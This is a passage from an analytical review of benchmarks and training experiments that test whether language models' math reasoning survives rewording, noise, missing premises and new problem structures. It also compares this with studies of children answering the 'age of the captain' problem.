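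The token limit matters here too, because all the problems in a prompt share it. In this experiment, the version of the paper that uses only AIME 2024 counted an answer that hit the limit as correct, because the model might still have been working on the last problem. If applied throughout, that rule could hide part of a decline but not create one. Counting such answers as failures could exaggerate a decline or create one.

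The experiment shows that long working can hurt a model's performance even when every problem is in its usual form. Because the model had nothing to decode, the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss on scrambled problems came from decoding.

### Rewording by a teacher: MathRobust-LV

Ordinary rewording avoids the decoding problem. For *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) took 130 competition problems, half from MATH and half from other past contests, and had two language models write four new versions of each. The new versions change the story, phrasing and variable names, but are meant to keep the numbers, method and answer. The team checked them by hand and corrected some.

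A model that depends on the familiar wording of a problem should do worse on these versions. The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of the 34 models tested.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.7 | 96.9 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 96.3 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.6 | 91.2 | −3.5 |
| Claude Opus | 75.4 | 72.1 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 84.8 | −4.4 |
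| Qwen3-8B | 77.6 | 79.4 | +1.8 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.4 | 63.8 | −11.5 |

Accuracy fell for 28 of the 34 models, and the average change across all 34 was a drop of about 2.5 percentage points. GPT-5's drop equals one problem out of 130. For a model that solves 80% of the originals, chance alone gives a standard error of about 3.5 points on 130 problems. Comparing each problem with its own rewordings reduces this error, but many of the individual drops are still weak evidence. More models lost accuracy than chance would suggest, though they all faced the same rewordings, so a few faulty ones could lower many scores.

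One of the published examples does seem to be faulty. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate 12, and each is paid per dog. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4x more dogs or if x of Nate's dogs went to Denali. This gives

(16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x),

so x = 5. In the new version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio of her first editions to his signed copies would be the same if she acquired 4y more first editions or if he gave her y signed copies. But signed copies don't add to her first editions, so a literal reader would write

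(16 + 4y)/12 = 16/(12 − y),

and get y = 8. The answer key still says 5.

This example may have influenced the design of the test. Kirtane and colleagues first compared four degrees of rewording on a single problem, apparently this one, and chose the most thorough partly because the best models did worst on it. OpenAI's o1-mini solved the original and the two lightest rewordings in all five attempts, and failed the other two every time. In the two it failed, the two people own different kinds of things, so one person's property no longer adds to the other's total. This change in meaning would explain the failures at least as well as sensitivity to wording would.

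Such errors can't be very common in the full set, since GPT-5 agreed with the key on 96.9% of the reworded problems. But a strong model may guess what the writer meant, and even a 2% or 3% error rate could account for the average fall. An error rate that low could hardly explain the whole loss of 11.5 points for OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, so wording probably matters for some small models.

The drops also tended to be larger on the problems from outside MATH. Claude Opus lost 0.4 points on the MATH half and 6.1 on the other half, and OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B lost 5.3 and 17.7. If the models had mainly been reciting MATH, we would expect larger drops on the MATH half. The difference may be partly because more than half of the outside problems are about counting and probability, where a small change in wording can change what should be counted. The outside problems are also harder for nearly all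 the models, and a model with a less reliable method may be more likely to fail when a problem is changed.

### Retesting only the problems a model failed

Rewording can also help a model. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) rewrote school problems that a model had answered incorrectly to resemble ones it had answered correctly. They tested five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

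For each failed problem, a program compared diagrams of sentence structure to find the most similar problem the model had solved. A language model then rewrote the failed problem using the solved problem's sentence structure, and the original model tried again. On GSM8K, each model solved between 13% and 32% of the problems it had previously failed. Adding these answers to the original scores raised Granite-7B from 24.0% to 35.7% and Qwen-7B from 84.5% to 88.9%. Williamson and colleagues take this as evidence that the models knew the mathematics but applied the wrong strategy to unfamiliar sentences.

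Accuracy can't fall under this scoring method because the team never rewrote the problems that the models had solved. Rewriting might have made some of those problems harder, but that couldn't lower the score.

Suppose a model faces 1,000 problems. It solves 700 in any wording and 100 in none, and it has an independent 50% chance on each wording of the other 200. It should get about 800 right at first. About 100 of the 200 it fails depend on the wording, so rewording only the failed problems should recover about 50. The reported score would rise from 80% to 85%, although the new wordings are no easier for the model than the old ones. Rewording all 1,000 problems would leave the expected score at 80%.

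The models always chose the most probable next token, so repeating the same text should have given the same wrong answer. The recoveries therefore show that the outcome depended on the text, but not that familiar sentence patterns were responsible, because another arbitrary rewording might have corrected as many answers.

Some rewritten problems were also easier to read. One original describes Rachel's birthday, her parents' wish for her to have fun and their arrival at the circus before giving the price of a ticket and the number they bought. The new version cuts most of this background. The team checked only ten pairs by hand, judging the meaning to be the same in each, but the experiment recovered more than 1,800 answers across the five models and four test collections.

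Williamson and colleagues also found that the GSM8K problems that the models failed had more complex sentences. Their complexity measure is the sum of three terms, the largest of which is the number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs in the problem. The measure therefore rises with length, although they describe it as independent of length. Longer school problems usually need more steps, so a higher score may reflect harder mathematics. In an appendix, they propose a fairer experiment that they didn't have time to run. They would rewrite the most complex quarter of all problems, whether or not the model had solved them, and compare accuracy before and after.

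### Typing errors, stray symbols and shuffled sentences

Real users make mistakes that a careful rewording doesn't include. In *GSM-Noise*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 220 templates from school problems and added four kinds of noise: irrelevant sentences, grammar and spelling errors, stray symbols, and shuffled sentences with the question kept last. They used five levels of noise, and at the highest, every available irrelevant sentence appears and most sentences contain a language error.

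| Model | No noise (%) | Highest noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.6 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o | 88.9 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 | 56.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.2 | 39.8 |

The scores of the two reasoning models, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, barely changed. QwQ-32B may have had a slight advantage because it helped the team find faulty templates, but o3-mini had no such role. Zhang and colleagues observed that models with a long chain of thought removed the noise one statement at a time. If these models had relied on shortcuts that depend on tidy wording, their results should have been worse, at least on school problems.

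Llama-3.1-70B scored 58.9% at the fourth level, almost 10 points below its score at the fifth, and Qwen2.5-72B had a similar dip. The levels must therefore differ in more than the amount of noise, perhaps because some of the generated problems were harder.

Tests with one type of noise at a time help to explain the larger falls. With a language error in every sentence, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell only from 77.3% to 75.9%. With all the irrelevant sentences added instead, it fell to 68.6%, about as low as with all the noise together. Most of this model's loss therefore seems to come from distractors, as in GSM-NoOp.

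Zhang and colleagues also told the models to write out a clean version of the problem before solving it. At the highest noise level, this raised accuracy from 56.1% to 62.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 68.4% to 73.4% for Llama-3.1-70B, but lowered it from 83.2% to 80.9% for GPT-4o. For the first two models, part of the difficulty was extracting the problem from the text, since they solved more problems after restating them.

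## Problems with no answer: SOOHAK's refusal set

If an edit removes a necessary fact from a problem or adds a contradiction, the right response is to say that the problem can't be solved as written. Almost every problem in a textbook or training set has an answer, so training rarely penalizes a model for always giving one. This habit is a suspected shortcut, and flawed problems can reveal it.

A calculation shows how training could teach the habit. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer or for correctly calling a problem flawed, and nothing otherwise. Let f be the probability that a problem is flawed, and a the model's chance of solving it if it is sound. Answering earns (1 − f)a points on average, and calling the problem flawed earns f. If one problem in five is flawed, the model should call a problem flawed whenever a is below 25%. If no training problem is flawed, answering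 is better even with a 1% chance of being right.

### Flawed submissions to a research benchmark

*SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents 439 new problems by 64 mathematicians. Of these, 340 are sound, mostly at graduate level or above, and the other 99 are flawed. Contributors submitted the flawed ones as ordinary problems without noticing the flaws, and reviewers rejected them because they contained a contradiction, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer.

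A model gets credit for a flawed problem only if its response states that the problem has no well-defined answer as written, ideally with the reason. Specific answers count as wrong, as do refusals that don't address the mathematics. Each model had three attempts at every problem. The table gives results in percent for eight of the eleven models.

| Model | Sound problems, average | Flawed problems, average | Flawed problems, at least one success in three |
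|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 9.6 | 49.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.3 | 43.8 | 60.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 15.7 | 43.1 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 43.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 30.4 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Kimi-2.5 | 13.9 | 30.0 | 42.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4 | 26.6 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

No model reached an average of 50% on the flawed problems. GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored highest, although it was among the weakest on the sound problems. The largest Qwen3 model scored below 3%. Some smaller Qwen3 models did better, and the one with 32 billion parameters succeeded at least once on 28.3% of the flawed problems.

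GLM-5's two scores on the flawed problems also imply that, on at least 36 of the 99, it reported a flaw in some attempts but not in others. Its average of 49.5% therefore understates how many flaws it could find.

Son and colleagues conclude that more computation improves solving but not refusal. When they gave GPT-OSS-120B a higher reasoning setting and five times as many tokens, the share of sound problems it solved at least once rose from 18.5% to 29.7%, while the share of flawed problems it refused went from 60.6% to 55.6%. With only 99 flawed problems, the standard error of the second difference is about 7 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a modest gain or loss.

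The effect of model size is also less clear than the conclusion suggests. In the standard Qwen3 series, the share of sound problems solved rose steadily with size, from 2.9% to 15.3%. The share of flawed problems recognised was 11.1% for the smallest model, 5.1% for the next two, and 21.2% and 28.3% for the two largest. Size may help with refusal, but much less regularly than it helps with solving.

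These scores don't distinguish a habit of answering from a failure to notice the flaw. Finding a flaw in advanced mathematics can take as much expertise as solving the problem, so a model may have missed it for the same reason the problem's writer did. The benchmark's human teams worked only on sound problems, so there is no human score for comparison. Son and colleagues also don't report how often models called sound problems flawed, which matters because a model that rejected every problem would score 100% on the flawed set.

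### A book at an unknown discount

The SOOHAK team is keeping its problems private until late 2026, and its paper prints none of the flawed ones. Simpler problems make it easier to see what goes wrong. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and checked by hand that none could still be solved.

In one problem, Kyle buys a book for $19.50, which is 25% below its original price, so the original price is $19.50 / 0.75 = $26. The edited version keeps the question about the original price but leaves out the discount. GPT-4o replied that the discount was needed and offered to finish the calculation. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, soon noted that the price was impossible to determine without a discount, but it continued for dozens of paragraphs, then assumed a 25% discount and answered $26.

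That is the answer to the original problem. The match could be a coincidence, since 25% discounts are common, but DeepSeek-R1 may have seen this GSM8K problem in training. Contamination can make a missing fact harder to notice or easier to fill in.

The table shows how often six models pointed out that a number was missing and how many tokens they wrote on average. The first three are ordinary models and the last three are reasoning models.

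| Model | Missing number pointed out (%) | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, incomplete problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9 | 212 | 202 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5 | 156 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44.0 | 246 | 219 |
| o1 | 55.7 | 348 | 838 |
| o3-mini | 23.7 | 384 | 1,516 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5 | 1,226 | 3,246 |

All six models rejected fewer than 2% of the complete problems, so their correct refusals don't come from a general tendency to refuse. Most of the reasoning models did worse than the ordinary ones and wrote far more. But o1 had the best score, so a long chain of thought doesn't necessarily make a model worse at rejecting incomplete problems.

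Models often doubted that a problem could be solved but answered it anyway. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the first sign of such doubt in the chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt on 95.5% of the incomplete GSM8K problems, on average in its second step, yet it declined to answer only 16.5% of them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it in their answers. The 95.5% figure may be inflated, because reasoning models question themselves a great deal even when nothing is wrong, and Fan and colleagues don't report how often the models voiced the same doubt about complete problems.

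The team also paired SVAMP stories with the wrong questions. For example, a story about Paco's cookies is followed by a question about how many pencils "she" has. GPT-4o rejected 96.3% of these problems, o1 99.0% and DeepSeek-R1 84.3%, so none of these models can have simply learned to answer everything. They are much more likely to answer when the problem looks complete and a plausible assumption would fill the gap.

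### Whether training for reasoning makes it worse

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, compared reasoning models with the models they were made from. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Others lack a necessary fact, such as one that asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The team made GSM8K problems unanswerable by deleting the story and keeping the final question, the reverse of what Patel and colleagues had done with their small networks.

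The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model held back from a definite answer. Adding a caveat or asking for more information counted as holding back. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details. Average recall was 66%, 64% and 68% for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so size made almost no difference among them.

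Training for reasoning lowered recall by an average of 24 percentage points in two open-weight models. Qwen2.5-32B had an average recall of 71%, while s1.1, a reasoning model built from it, had 43%. Llama 3.3 70B had 66%, and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had 46%. Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions. Both reasoning models did better than their predecessors on questions that have answers, by 5 and 3 points.

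Each pair started from the same model, so differences in size or original training data can't explain the drop. The test procedure might explain some of it. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped the reasoning after 4,000 tokens and, for s1.1, inserted the words "Final Answer:", which prompt the model to answer. But the procedure can't be the main cause, because Fan and colleagues used the models' standard chat format and still found a 28-point gap between Qwen2.5-32B and s1.1 on the incomplete GSM8K problems.

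The two reasoning models had learned by imitating written chains of thought. The evidence that reinforcement learning also makes refusal worse is weaker. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered average recall from 53% to 51% in the smaller model and from 67% to 66% in the larger one. OpenAI's o1 had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. Reasoning training clearly made refusal worse in some models, but the effect seems to depend on the training method.

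Longer reasoning did not fix this failure. As Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems improved, but its recall stayed about the same on the GSM8K questions without a story and fell on another set of unanswerable word problems. More reasoning effort had mixed results for o1.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in training favour definite answers. Fan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning does too little to limit the length of a chain of thought, and that other models pick up the habit by imitation. To test whether imitation has this effect, they trained a small Qwen2.5 model on DeepSeek-R1's responses to 50 formulas with undefined symbols, such as ln(a + b). The model then wrote more and declined fewer incomplete GSM8K problems. But DeepSeek-R1 had declined only 6% of the formulas,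 so about 47 of the 50 responses were examples of answering a question that has no answer. The experiment therefore shows that a few bad examples can teach the habit, but not that ordinary reasoning training does.

### The age of the captain

Children make the same kind of mistake. A team at Grenoble's institute for research on mathematics teaching asked 97 French pupils, aged about seven to nine, how old a ship's captain is if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on board (*Quel est l'âge du capitaine?*, 1980). Seventy-six of them used the numbers to work out an age.

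The team then gave problems like this to 13 more classes and asked the pupils what they thought of them. Of the 171 younger pupils, 127 (74%) took the problems seriously, compared with 23 of the 118 pupils aged about nine to eleven (19%). Even older pupils can try to solve such problems. Robert Kaplinsky, an American mathematics educator, told 32 eighth-graders that a flock had 125 sheep and 5 dogs and asked for the shepherd's age. Twenty-four gave a number, and 12 of them had divided 125 by 5 to get 25.

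One of the French pupils explained that division seemed right because it made the shepherd 25, a reasonable age, while adding gave 130 and subtracting gave 120, which were both too old. In another class, 9 of 28 pupils rejected a problem about a captain and some sheep, but then answered that a teacher with seven rows of four tables was 28. One of them called the second problem less silly than the first. Another child, given only a number of red pencils, calculated his own age as 20. When an adult pointed out that the boy knew this was wrong, he blamed the adult for not giving him the right numbers.

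These children could reason, and some reasoned carefully when choosing an operation. Answering a senseless problem is therefore poor evidence that a solver can't reason. The solver may not have checked whether the problem made sense, or may have seen that it didn't and answered anyway, as DeepSeek-R1 did with Kyle's book. This doesn't show that language models reason, since a child and a model can make the same mistake for different reasons. The mistake also became much rarer among children within a few years of schooling, while larger language models haven't dependably improved in the same way.

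### When the instructions allow for a flaw

A pupil who trusts the teacher will assume that a problem has an answer and try to find the one the teacher wants. In 2018, the captain problem appeared on a test for fifth-graders in Nanchong, China.

Wendy Wu reported in the South China Morning Post that one pupil answered that the captain was 36 and explained that he was narcissistic enough to match the number of animals to his age. Another reasoned that he must be at least 18, because the law doesn't let minors operate a vessel. Both apparently noticed that the problem lacked information and invented something to supply it.

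Language models may do the same. A model that assumes a 25% discount may be trying to give the user what they seem to want, much as a careful reader might try to make sense of an ambiguous distractor in GSM-NoOp. DeepSeek-R1's final response did label the 25% as an assumption, but Fan and colleagues judged only the last two paragraphs of each response, so the scoring would miss a caveat placed earlier.

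If models answer flawed problems because the user seems to expect an answer, they should refuse more often when their instructions say that a problem may be flawed. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's question) describing situations in which a model should not answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models then refused unanswerable questions more often, and the share of their refusals that were mistaken did not rise significantly.

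The models therefore fail at least partly because of what they treat as an acceptable response. Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it fixes a deeper inability to reason about uncertainty. Their prompt also described the kinds of flaw to look for, so it may have helped the models find flaws as well as report them. Testing a prompt that only allowed refusal would separate the two effects.

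The errors on SOOHAK are harder to excuse as guesses at what the asker meant. When a problem omits a discount, it is obvious what kind of information is missing, but a contradiction in a research problem often has no obvious fix, and a mathematician would want to hear about it. Son and colleagues don't report scores with a warning that problems may be flawed, so it is unknown how much of the failure a warning would remove.

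## Models trained on data the experimenter controls

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so when a model fails a changed problem, outsiders can only guess how much that problem differs from the ones it was trained on. Researchers who generate the training data themselves know exactly what a model was trained on, so they can tell whether a test problem is out of distribution and can rule out contamination. However, they mostly work with small models and artificial problems.

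Two such experiments led to opposite conclusions. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, 2025) trained models on letter puzzles and found that the models' reasoning broke down as soon as the test differed from the training data. Ye, Xu and colleagues (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024) trained a model on word problems and found that it could solve longer problems than any it had seen in training.

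### Letter puzzles

The puzzles use two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end. Applying F1 to APPL gives NCCY, and applying F2 to NCCY gives CCYN. The model reads the string and the names of the operations, writes the intermediate string as its chain of thought, and then gives the answer. Its parameters start out random, so everything it learns about the alphabet comes from the puzzles.

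The table shows how often the whole response was correct, with an example of each kind of test.

| Test | Operations in training | Operations in the test | Fully correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | F1 F2 | F1 F2 | 100 |
| New combination | F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 0.01 |
| One new operation | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0 |
| Only new operations | F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 0 |

The mistakes followed the training data closely. One model had trained only on F1 followed by F2. When Zhao and colleagues asked it to apply F1 twice to HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC after the first step but then applied F2 and answered HFCU. The correct answer is HUSP, because shifting a letter by 13 places twice returns it to where it started.

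In the new-combination test, the model always produced the correct intermediate string but got only 0.01% of the answers right. Even these were probably coincidences, because F1 and F2 have the same effect on a few strings, such as ANAN. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%, so a model that always applied F2 next would score about 0.01%.

A model can also reach the right answer through wrong steps. A model trained only on puzzles that apply F1 and then F2 answered every puzzle with the reverse order correctly, but its intermediate string was always wrong because it still applied F1 first. Its final answers were correct because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. When the team replaced F1 with an operation that reverses the string, the order did matter, and accuracy fell to zero. For example, moving the first letter of APPL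 to the end and then reversing the string gives ALPP, while reversing first gives PPAL.

Changes in length had a similar effect. A model trained only on four-letter strings got every string of two, three, five or six letters wrong, and in one published example it answered a five-letter puzzle with four letters.

### What the puzzles left open

In the new-combination test, every training puzzle that started with F1 continued with F2. The rules "after F1, use F2" and "use the operation named next" therefore fitted the training data equally well. The model learned the first, narrower rule, much as the network in Geirhos and colleagues' toy example learned location instead of shape. This is a clear case of a shortcut because we know which rules the data allowed.

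The last two rows of the table are much weaker evidence because they test an operation that never occurred in training, so the model could not have learned what its name meant. A person who had seen only F2 could not guess what F1 does either.

Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2B·D + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R_train is the average loss on n training examples, R_test is the expected loss on test problems, and B is the largest possible loss. D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions assign to the same set of problems. D ranges from 0 to 1.

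The theorem limits how large the error can be, but it doesn't imply that the error must grow with D. A model that had learned the right rule would have no loss at any distance. If the training and test data have no problems in common, as in the last three rows of the table, D is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed B.

The failures were also easy to repair. A model quickly learned the new task when the team fine-tuned it on data in which about 3 examples in 20,000 came from that task. Such fine-tuning only adds one more task to the familiar range, which is why Zhao and colleagues call it a patch. But so few examples can't have taught the model the answers for hundreds of thousands of strings. It must have learned a rule that covers all of them, probably by reusing operations it already knew. Fine-tuning worked less well for unfamiliar arrangements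 of letters, where accuracy recovered only if the new examples were close to the test strings.

### Longer word problems

Ye and colleagues built iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems and whose wording GSM-DC later borrowed. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment and gives an example about animals in a salt marsh. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut). Each marsh has 21 manatees, 3 more than the number of ilea per manatee. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees, also 21. The question is how many organs the marsh has.

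The text doesn't give the number of organs a manatee has, so the model must work out that it needs to add ilea and glands. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 18 + 21 = 39 becomes 16, and 21 × 16 = 336 becomes 14, which is the answer. Another sentence, about walruses, is irrelevant.

Ye and colleagues trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on problems with up to 15 operations and tested it on problems with 20 to 23. In a harder series, the limits were 21 in training and 32 in testing. They made sure that none of the billions of possible solution structures appeared in both training and test problems. The model solved 99% of new problems of familiar length and around 80% of the hardest ones. They concluded that it had learned a reasoning skill, because it could not have memorised the solutions.

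When Puduppully and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy was 98.8% on problems with 15 operations, 83.3% with 20 and 58.0% with 23. Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the model solved many problems longer than any it had trained on. But the unfamiliar length itself made the model less reliable, beyond the effect of the extra steps. If each operation had stayed as reliable as it was in problems with 15, accuracy with 23 would still have been about 98%.

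### Whether the model knew what it needed

The model almost never calculated a quantity that the answer didn't require. For example, if the task was to find Y given X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, the model would work out X and Y but not E. Ye and colleagues took this as a sign that the model plans before it writes, and they found further support in its internal values.

Puduppully and colleagues question this argument because all the training solutions were as short as possible. When they trained models on solutions with unneeded steps instead, the models wrote unneeded steps too. The model's short solutions are therefore partly a style it copied. But to copy this style on a new problem, a model still needs some way to tell which quantities matter.

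That method might itself be a shortcut. When Puduppully and colleagues kept a problem's text but asked about a different quantity, their model sometimes calculated things that only the original question needed. The model had never seen that question, so the problems the program builds must have contained clues to it. The effect seems small. In a similar earlier test by Ye and colleagues, the models' correct solutions contained on average less than one unneeded operation, even on the longest problems.

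The repetition also found that correct answers often came from faulty steps. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid solution, and more than half of these solutions had no arithmetic or formatting errors but used the wrong quantities. Counting only valid solutions lowers accuracy on problems with 23 operations from 58.0% to about 40%. However, the check is strict and rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if that quantity happens to have the right value.

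In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues paired each training problem with the written solution to a different problem, followed by the correct answer to the original one. The model never wrote a valid solution but still answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly. It solved nearly all problems with up to four operations but only about 20% of those with fifteen, close to what it could get by always answering zero. Such a model can evidently do short calculations without writing them down, but long ones need useful intermediate steps.

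### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments differ most in how varied their training data was. Each letter-puzzle model was trained on at most a few combinations of operations, often with a single length of string, so a rule as narrow as "always write four letters" was never wrong on the training data. The word problems covered every length up to 15 operations and an enormous number of structures. A model that always wrote the same number of steps would have failed on most of them, so training would have pushed it towards a more general rule.

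The tests also differed. Ye and colleagues tested longer chains of familiar steps, while Zhao and colleagues tested new steps or combinations as well. The success on iGSM therefore doesn't show that a model can combine its skills in a new way. Despite the failure on the letter puzzles, a model with more varied training might still be able to.

### Harder, combined and new methods

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. Because they started from an existing model, they knew only the last part of its training data. They wrote 40 templates for competition-style problems, with several levels of complexity, and rewarded the model for correct answers on 1,000 problems at a time.

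Training on the two easiest levels often improved accuracy on the next level. On Zebra Logic, puzzles in which clues determine who owns what, the model started at about 30% accuracy and gained 61 percentage points on the training levels and 53 on the harder one. In geometry, it gained 31 points on the training levels but only 8 on the harder one. For greatest common divisors, accuracy on the third level rose from 6% to 10%, while accuracy on the fifth stayed at 3% even after training on the first four.

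Combining skills was harder. In one experiment, the model was trained to find the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and, separately, the roots of polynomials. It was then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1. Across such experiments, the model improved a great deal on the separate skills but seldom on problems that needed both.

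Other tests required a method that the practice problems did not. The model learned to solve equations by trying out fractions, for example, and then had to solve

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0,

which no fraction satisfies. The substitution x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic equation in t⁵. One solution is t⁵ = 8, so x is 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5), or about 0.196. On most tests of this kind, the model's accuracy was near zero both before and after training.

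This result is somewhat expected, because reinforcement learning strengthens methods that earn a reward, and the new method earned none on the practice problems. The new problems were also very hard, and the study did not compare them with equally hard problems that a familiar method would solve.

Problems about the rank of a matrix were an exception. Before training, the model scored unusually well on the version that needed a new method, but training on the ordinary version lowered that score. Since the model could already solve some of these problems, the drop is the study's best evidence that training can create a shortcut.

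### Training with distractors

If shortcuts come from gaps in the training data, filling the gaps should remove them. Yang and colleagues tried this with GSM-DC. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, on 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps, then tested it on problems with up to 22. The table shows the percentage of solutions in which every step was correct.

| Training problems | Up to 15 steps, distractors | 16–22 steps, distractors | Up to 15 steps, no distractors | 16–22 steps, no distractors |
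|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 35.9 | 13.2 | 82.0 | 17.1 |
| Few distractors | 64.8 | 6.9 | 67.3 | 7.1 |
| Many distractors | 78.0 | 18.6 | 82.3 | 19.9 |

Within the trained range, training with many distractors nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy they cause. Distractors lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points in the model never trained on them, but by only 4 points in the model trained with many. The two models did equally well on problems without distractors.

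Beyond 15 steps, this training improved scores by only about 5 points. Distractors were no longer the main difficulty, because the same model scored just 19.9% on long problems without them. It seems the model could still ignore distractors but could no longer solve most long problems. This doesn't prove a general ability to ignore distractors, since the same program wrote them for training and testing. Sentences like the one about Oliver's small kiwis would be a better test.

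Adding only a few distractors in training hurt performance on long problems. Yang and colleagues conclude that distractors have to be challenging to help, though differences between training runs might also explain part of the drop.

The poor GSM-DC scores on long problems contrast with the iGSM results, where a much smaller model, also trained on problems with at most 15 operations, correctly answered 83.3% of problems with 20. GSM-DC's scoring is stricter, but another likely reason is that the iGSM model trained on a constant supply of new problems instead of a fixed set of 30,000. More varied training problems within a range probably help a model solve problems beyond it.

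### Training with changed numbers

In *AdaR*, Lai, Geng and colleagues (2025) change the numbers in problems to stop reinforcement learning from rewarding flawed reasoning. Suppose a problem asks how many pens are in 2 boxes of 2. A model that adds gets 4 and earns the same reward as one that multiplies. With 3 boxes of 5, only multiplication gives the right answer.

The method resembles that of Barker and colleagues. A program must reproduce the original answer before it computes new ones. Each number changes at random by up to five times its original value but keeps its sign. The team keeps a new version of a problem only if another model, given the program, reaches the same answer as the program. This check should remove impossible problems, such as choosing 20 items from a set of 10.

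The team fine-tuned three models on 9,000 problems with written solutions, then trained each one with reinforcement learning, either on 9,000 other problems or on changed versions of the first 9,000. The table compares average accuracy in percent. The school-level tests are GSM8K, three versions of GSM-Symbolic and the team's own set of changed problems. The harder tests are MATH, the 2025 AIME and two collections of university-level problems.

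| Model | School level, other problems | School level, changed numbers | Harder tests, other problems | Harder tests, changed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 77.8 | 84.7 | 30.6 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 66.6 | 68.1 | 20.5 | 23.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 54.5 | 60.1 | 9.3 | 9.9 |

Training on problems with changed numbers helped all three models, but only Qwen improved much on the harder tests. The paper's introduction reports an average gain of 8.5 points over MetaMath, an earlier method, but that figure is for Qwen alone. The other two models gained 2.7 and 1.5 points over MetaMath. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of MATH, so its rise from 61.7% to 75.9% on that test is hard to interpret. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model, its score rose from 10.9% to 14.3%, a gain of about one problem out of 30.

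Qwen's results suggest that the changed numbers themselves made a difference. When Lai and colleagues trained the model on 2,250 new problems, each in four versions, it scored 83.4% on the school-level tests, compared with 77.8% when they used 9,000 different problems.

The team also tested whether Qwen had become better at choosing a method or at calculating. They measured its choice of method by asking it to write a program that solves the problem, and its calculation by giving it the program and asking for the result. The table shows accuracy in percent.

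| Training | Writing the program | Calculating the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 75.2 | 54.9 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, other problems | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, changed numbers | 81.0 | 90.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model better at calculating but worse at choosing a method, as we would expect if the training had rewarded some shortcuts. Training on problems with changed numbers improved both skills, but calculating improved much more. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practice with a wider range of numbers.

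In this kind of training, all versions of a problem have the same solution method, so a model can learn to apply the method to any numbers without learning when it stops working. Training on edits that change the required method, like those in MATH-Perturb, would address this more directly.

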